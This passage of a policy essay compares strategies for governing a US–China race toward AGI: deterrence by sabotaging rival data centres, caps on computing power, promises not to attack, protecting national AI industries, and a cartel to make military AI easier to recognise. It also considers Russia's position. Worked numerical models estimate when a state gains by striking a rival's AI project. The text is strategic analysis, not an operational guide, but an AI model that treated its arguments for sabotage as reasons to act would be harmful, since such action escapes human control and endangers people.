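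A limit that is easy to check could affect rivals very unequally. Suppose governments capped each site at the computing power of 100,000 H100 chips, because larger sites are hard to hide. The Colossus 2 site in Tennessee has about eleven times that much, so its owner would have to close most of it. Huawei's large site in Inner Mongolia, at about 81,000, could stay open. If the limit instead matched the largest site in operation, the United States could keep its lead and China would have little reason to agree.

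Limiting the size of each site also doesn't limit total computing power. A company could connect ten permitted sites, or spread a recursion across them. Limits on chip production would be harder to evade because few factories make the best chips, but they would leave existing chips running. If better algorithms doubled what a chip could do each year, the same chips would do 32 times as much after five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits to hold AI capability steady.

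The economic loss would be large, because the chips and data centres that could support a recursion also run ordinary AI services. MIRI acknowledges that its approach would delay some other benefits of advanced AI but doesn't estimate the loss. A loss of 1% of world output would be more than $1 trillion a year.

Lost benefits also make deterrence harder, because a state gains less by obeying the rule. In the worked model, sabotage had to succeed more than 85% of the time to deter a leader for whom restraint was worth 10. If an early ban reduces the value of restraint to zero, the threshold rises to 95%.

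Sabotage might succeed more often against a site that is still under construction, and it would endanger fewer people and destroy fewer chips. But the attacker would be acting years before any danger, against a building whose owner might only want to serve more customers. MIRI asks why governments haven't already made such threats, beyond export controls. Until governments make them, rivals will probably doubt that they would attack so early.

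### Promises not to attack

Mazarr proposes replacing MAIM's central threat of sabotage with a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects. The two countries would also work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. The United States would use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that others would not expect it to subjugate them.

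The plan also calls for better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Besides protecting its AI industry, the United States would strengthen its cybersecurity, prepare to recover from disasters, and practise operating with damaged systems. Mazarr expects advanced AI to bring a series of separate dangers from misuse and loss of control, so he wants protections that would help against many of them.

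A promise not to attack is hard to verify, because hackers inside a rival's data centre may be spying, which Mazarr's plan allows, or preparing for sabotage. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work, and wants each to keep the ability to retaliate after an attack.

Parts of his plan also conflict. He wants to know as much as possible about Chinese projects, but suggests hiding and dispersing American ones. If China did the same, both countries would know less about each other's projects, and fears of a secret breakthrough would grow.

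The promise would be most reliable if AI advanced as gradually as Mazarr expects. If a government believed its rival was weeks from dominance, it might see keeping the promise as more dangerous than breaking it. The plan also provides no agreed way to stop a reckless project from endangering everyone. Supporters of MAIM would consider that a serious gap, even if they agreed the two countries should be more resilient.

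### Whether protection calms or alarms a rival

The United States could adopt AGI Rideout without anyone else's agreement. Frelinger and Mueller want to protect the American AI industry from attack and develop ways to counter the new weapons an adversary might gain from AI. They do not intend to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog critique, they also propose two new agencies, one to respond to AI threats and one to gather intelligence on them. The critique attributes to them the view that a sprint to AGI depends on too many assumptions: that the United States will arrive first, that the advantages will come quickly, that they will last, that rivals won't attack, and that society will cope with the disruption. If five such assumptions each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true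 would be only about one in three.

Supporters of MAIM advise against hardening AI projects because doing so might look like preparing to bid for dominance. The critique of Rideout likewise warns that Beijing might see American protection as the start of a breakout.

The effect depends partly on what a country protects. In the worked model, if sabotage worked 60% of the time, China would accept an expected harm of up to 30 to stop an American project with an even chance of bringing dominance. Protecting American data centres so that sabotage worked only 30% of the time would lower that figure to 15. China could achieve the same reduction by protecting its own nuclear forces and power grid well enough to halve the chance that an American project would bring dominance. Although the reduction is the same, only the Chinese protection would make the project less threatening to China.

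Building defences can provoke an attack that the finished defences would discourage. Suppose China thinks the American project has a 30% chance of bringing dominance if nobody interferes, and expects that chance to rise to 50% next year. Suppose also that it counts American dominance as a loss of 100 and the consequences of a strike, in either year, as a loss of 15. If sabotage works 60% of the time, striking now is worth 3 and striking next year is worth 15, so China waits. If it expects new defences to reduce the success rate to 20% by next year, a later strike would be worth −5, so China does better to strike now. A country that wants to protect its projects should therefore start building defences early, while rivals still think dominance is unlikely.

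In his chapter for the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller points out that a country can't fully protect its AI industry and also leave it exposed to reassure others. He thinks deliberate exposure would be difficult in practice because the American industry is large, has many duplicate parts, and belongs to companies that might object. Many protective measures add little to their owner's ability to attack. But they must be paid for in advance, whereas threats may cost little unless a government carries them out.

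Some of that spending could be useful even without an attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries that can cope with AI accidents will compete better, and that a modest advantage in resilience could become decisive over time.

AGI Rideout is weakest if a recursion produces a sudden leap, because keeping its data centres intact would help a country little against a rival that could disarm its nuclear forces. According to the critique, it is also inconsistent to doubt that governments can see AGI coming while relying on them to spot dangerous military uses in time. That objection is only partly convincing, since new weapons usually need factories and tests that spies can observe, although an AI-designed cyberweapon might need neither.

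### Separating military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower agreement, in which a "cartel" of leading states and companies would make military AI easier to recognise rather than limit AI in general. Members might have to put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware, or make the systems' decisions easier for people to interpret. Members would audit one another and make compliance a condition of receiving military AI.

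Companies might join to keep their access to government customers. Vaynman and Volpe compare them to American chemical companies, which stood to lose up to $600 million a year if they were left out of markets regulated by the Chemical Weapons Convention.

The proposal assumes that the first state to reach AGI would not gain a massive advantage it could use to eliminate its adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that if it did, the temptation to cheat could be too great for any agreement to hold. Their cartel therefore suits a world in which MAIM is less necessary. It also sets a different limit from MAIM's, because it could treat a recursion inside a commercial laboratory as civilian work until someone used the results to build a weapon.

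### Russia and other powers outside the race

Russia has enough nuclear weapons to destroy any country but can't compete with the United States or China in AI. Under MAIM, it could protect itself by sabotaging the leaders' projects as long as those projects remained vulnerable. It would have little to fear from retaliation against its own AI industry, but a wider war would be a serious danger.

An agreement between the United States and China could make Russia less secure. If the two countries reassured each other through inspections and then pursued superintelligence together, Russia would face their combined power. Hendrycks and Khoja's warning that a country in this position might choose preventive war would still apply. The United States and China could give Russia a share in the inspections and the off-switch, but Russia depends less on advanced AI, so it could halt everyone else's with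 little harm to itself.

MIRI does not analyse cases in which a third party makes the threats. Early limits on computing would suit Russia in some ways, because it would give up little and could watch large sites by satellite. But Russia could also undermine those limits by hosting a forbidden data centre, which other states would hesitate to bomb because Russia has nuclear weapons. Any limit on chip production would need the cooperation of Taiwan, which would lose much of its most important industry.

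Mazarr's proposed promises cover only the United States and China, and Russia couldn't follow his advice to stay level in AI. Russia could still protect its nuclear forces using his methods and those in AGI Rideout, and so worry less about others' progress. American efforts to counter new weapons could make Russia worry more if they included missile defences good enough to weaken its deterrent.

The cartel that Vaynman and Volpe describe would have stricter rules for outsiders than for members. They use the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a model. Russia helped set that group's rules for nuclear exports, while India, which was not a member, could not buy sensitive technology until it won an exemption in 2008. In an AI cartel, Russia might be the outsider. The members could offer Russia access to their AI if it accepted the rules, but they would have to convince it that they wouldn't cut off that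 access once they no longer feared Russian sabotage.
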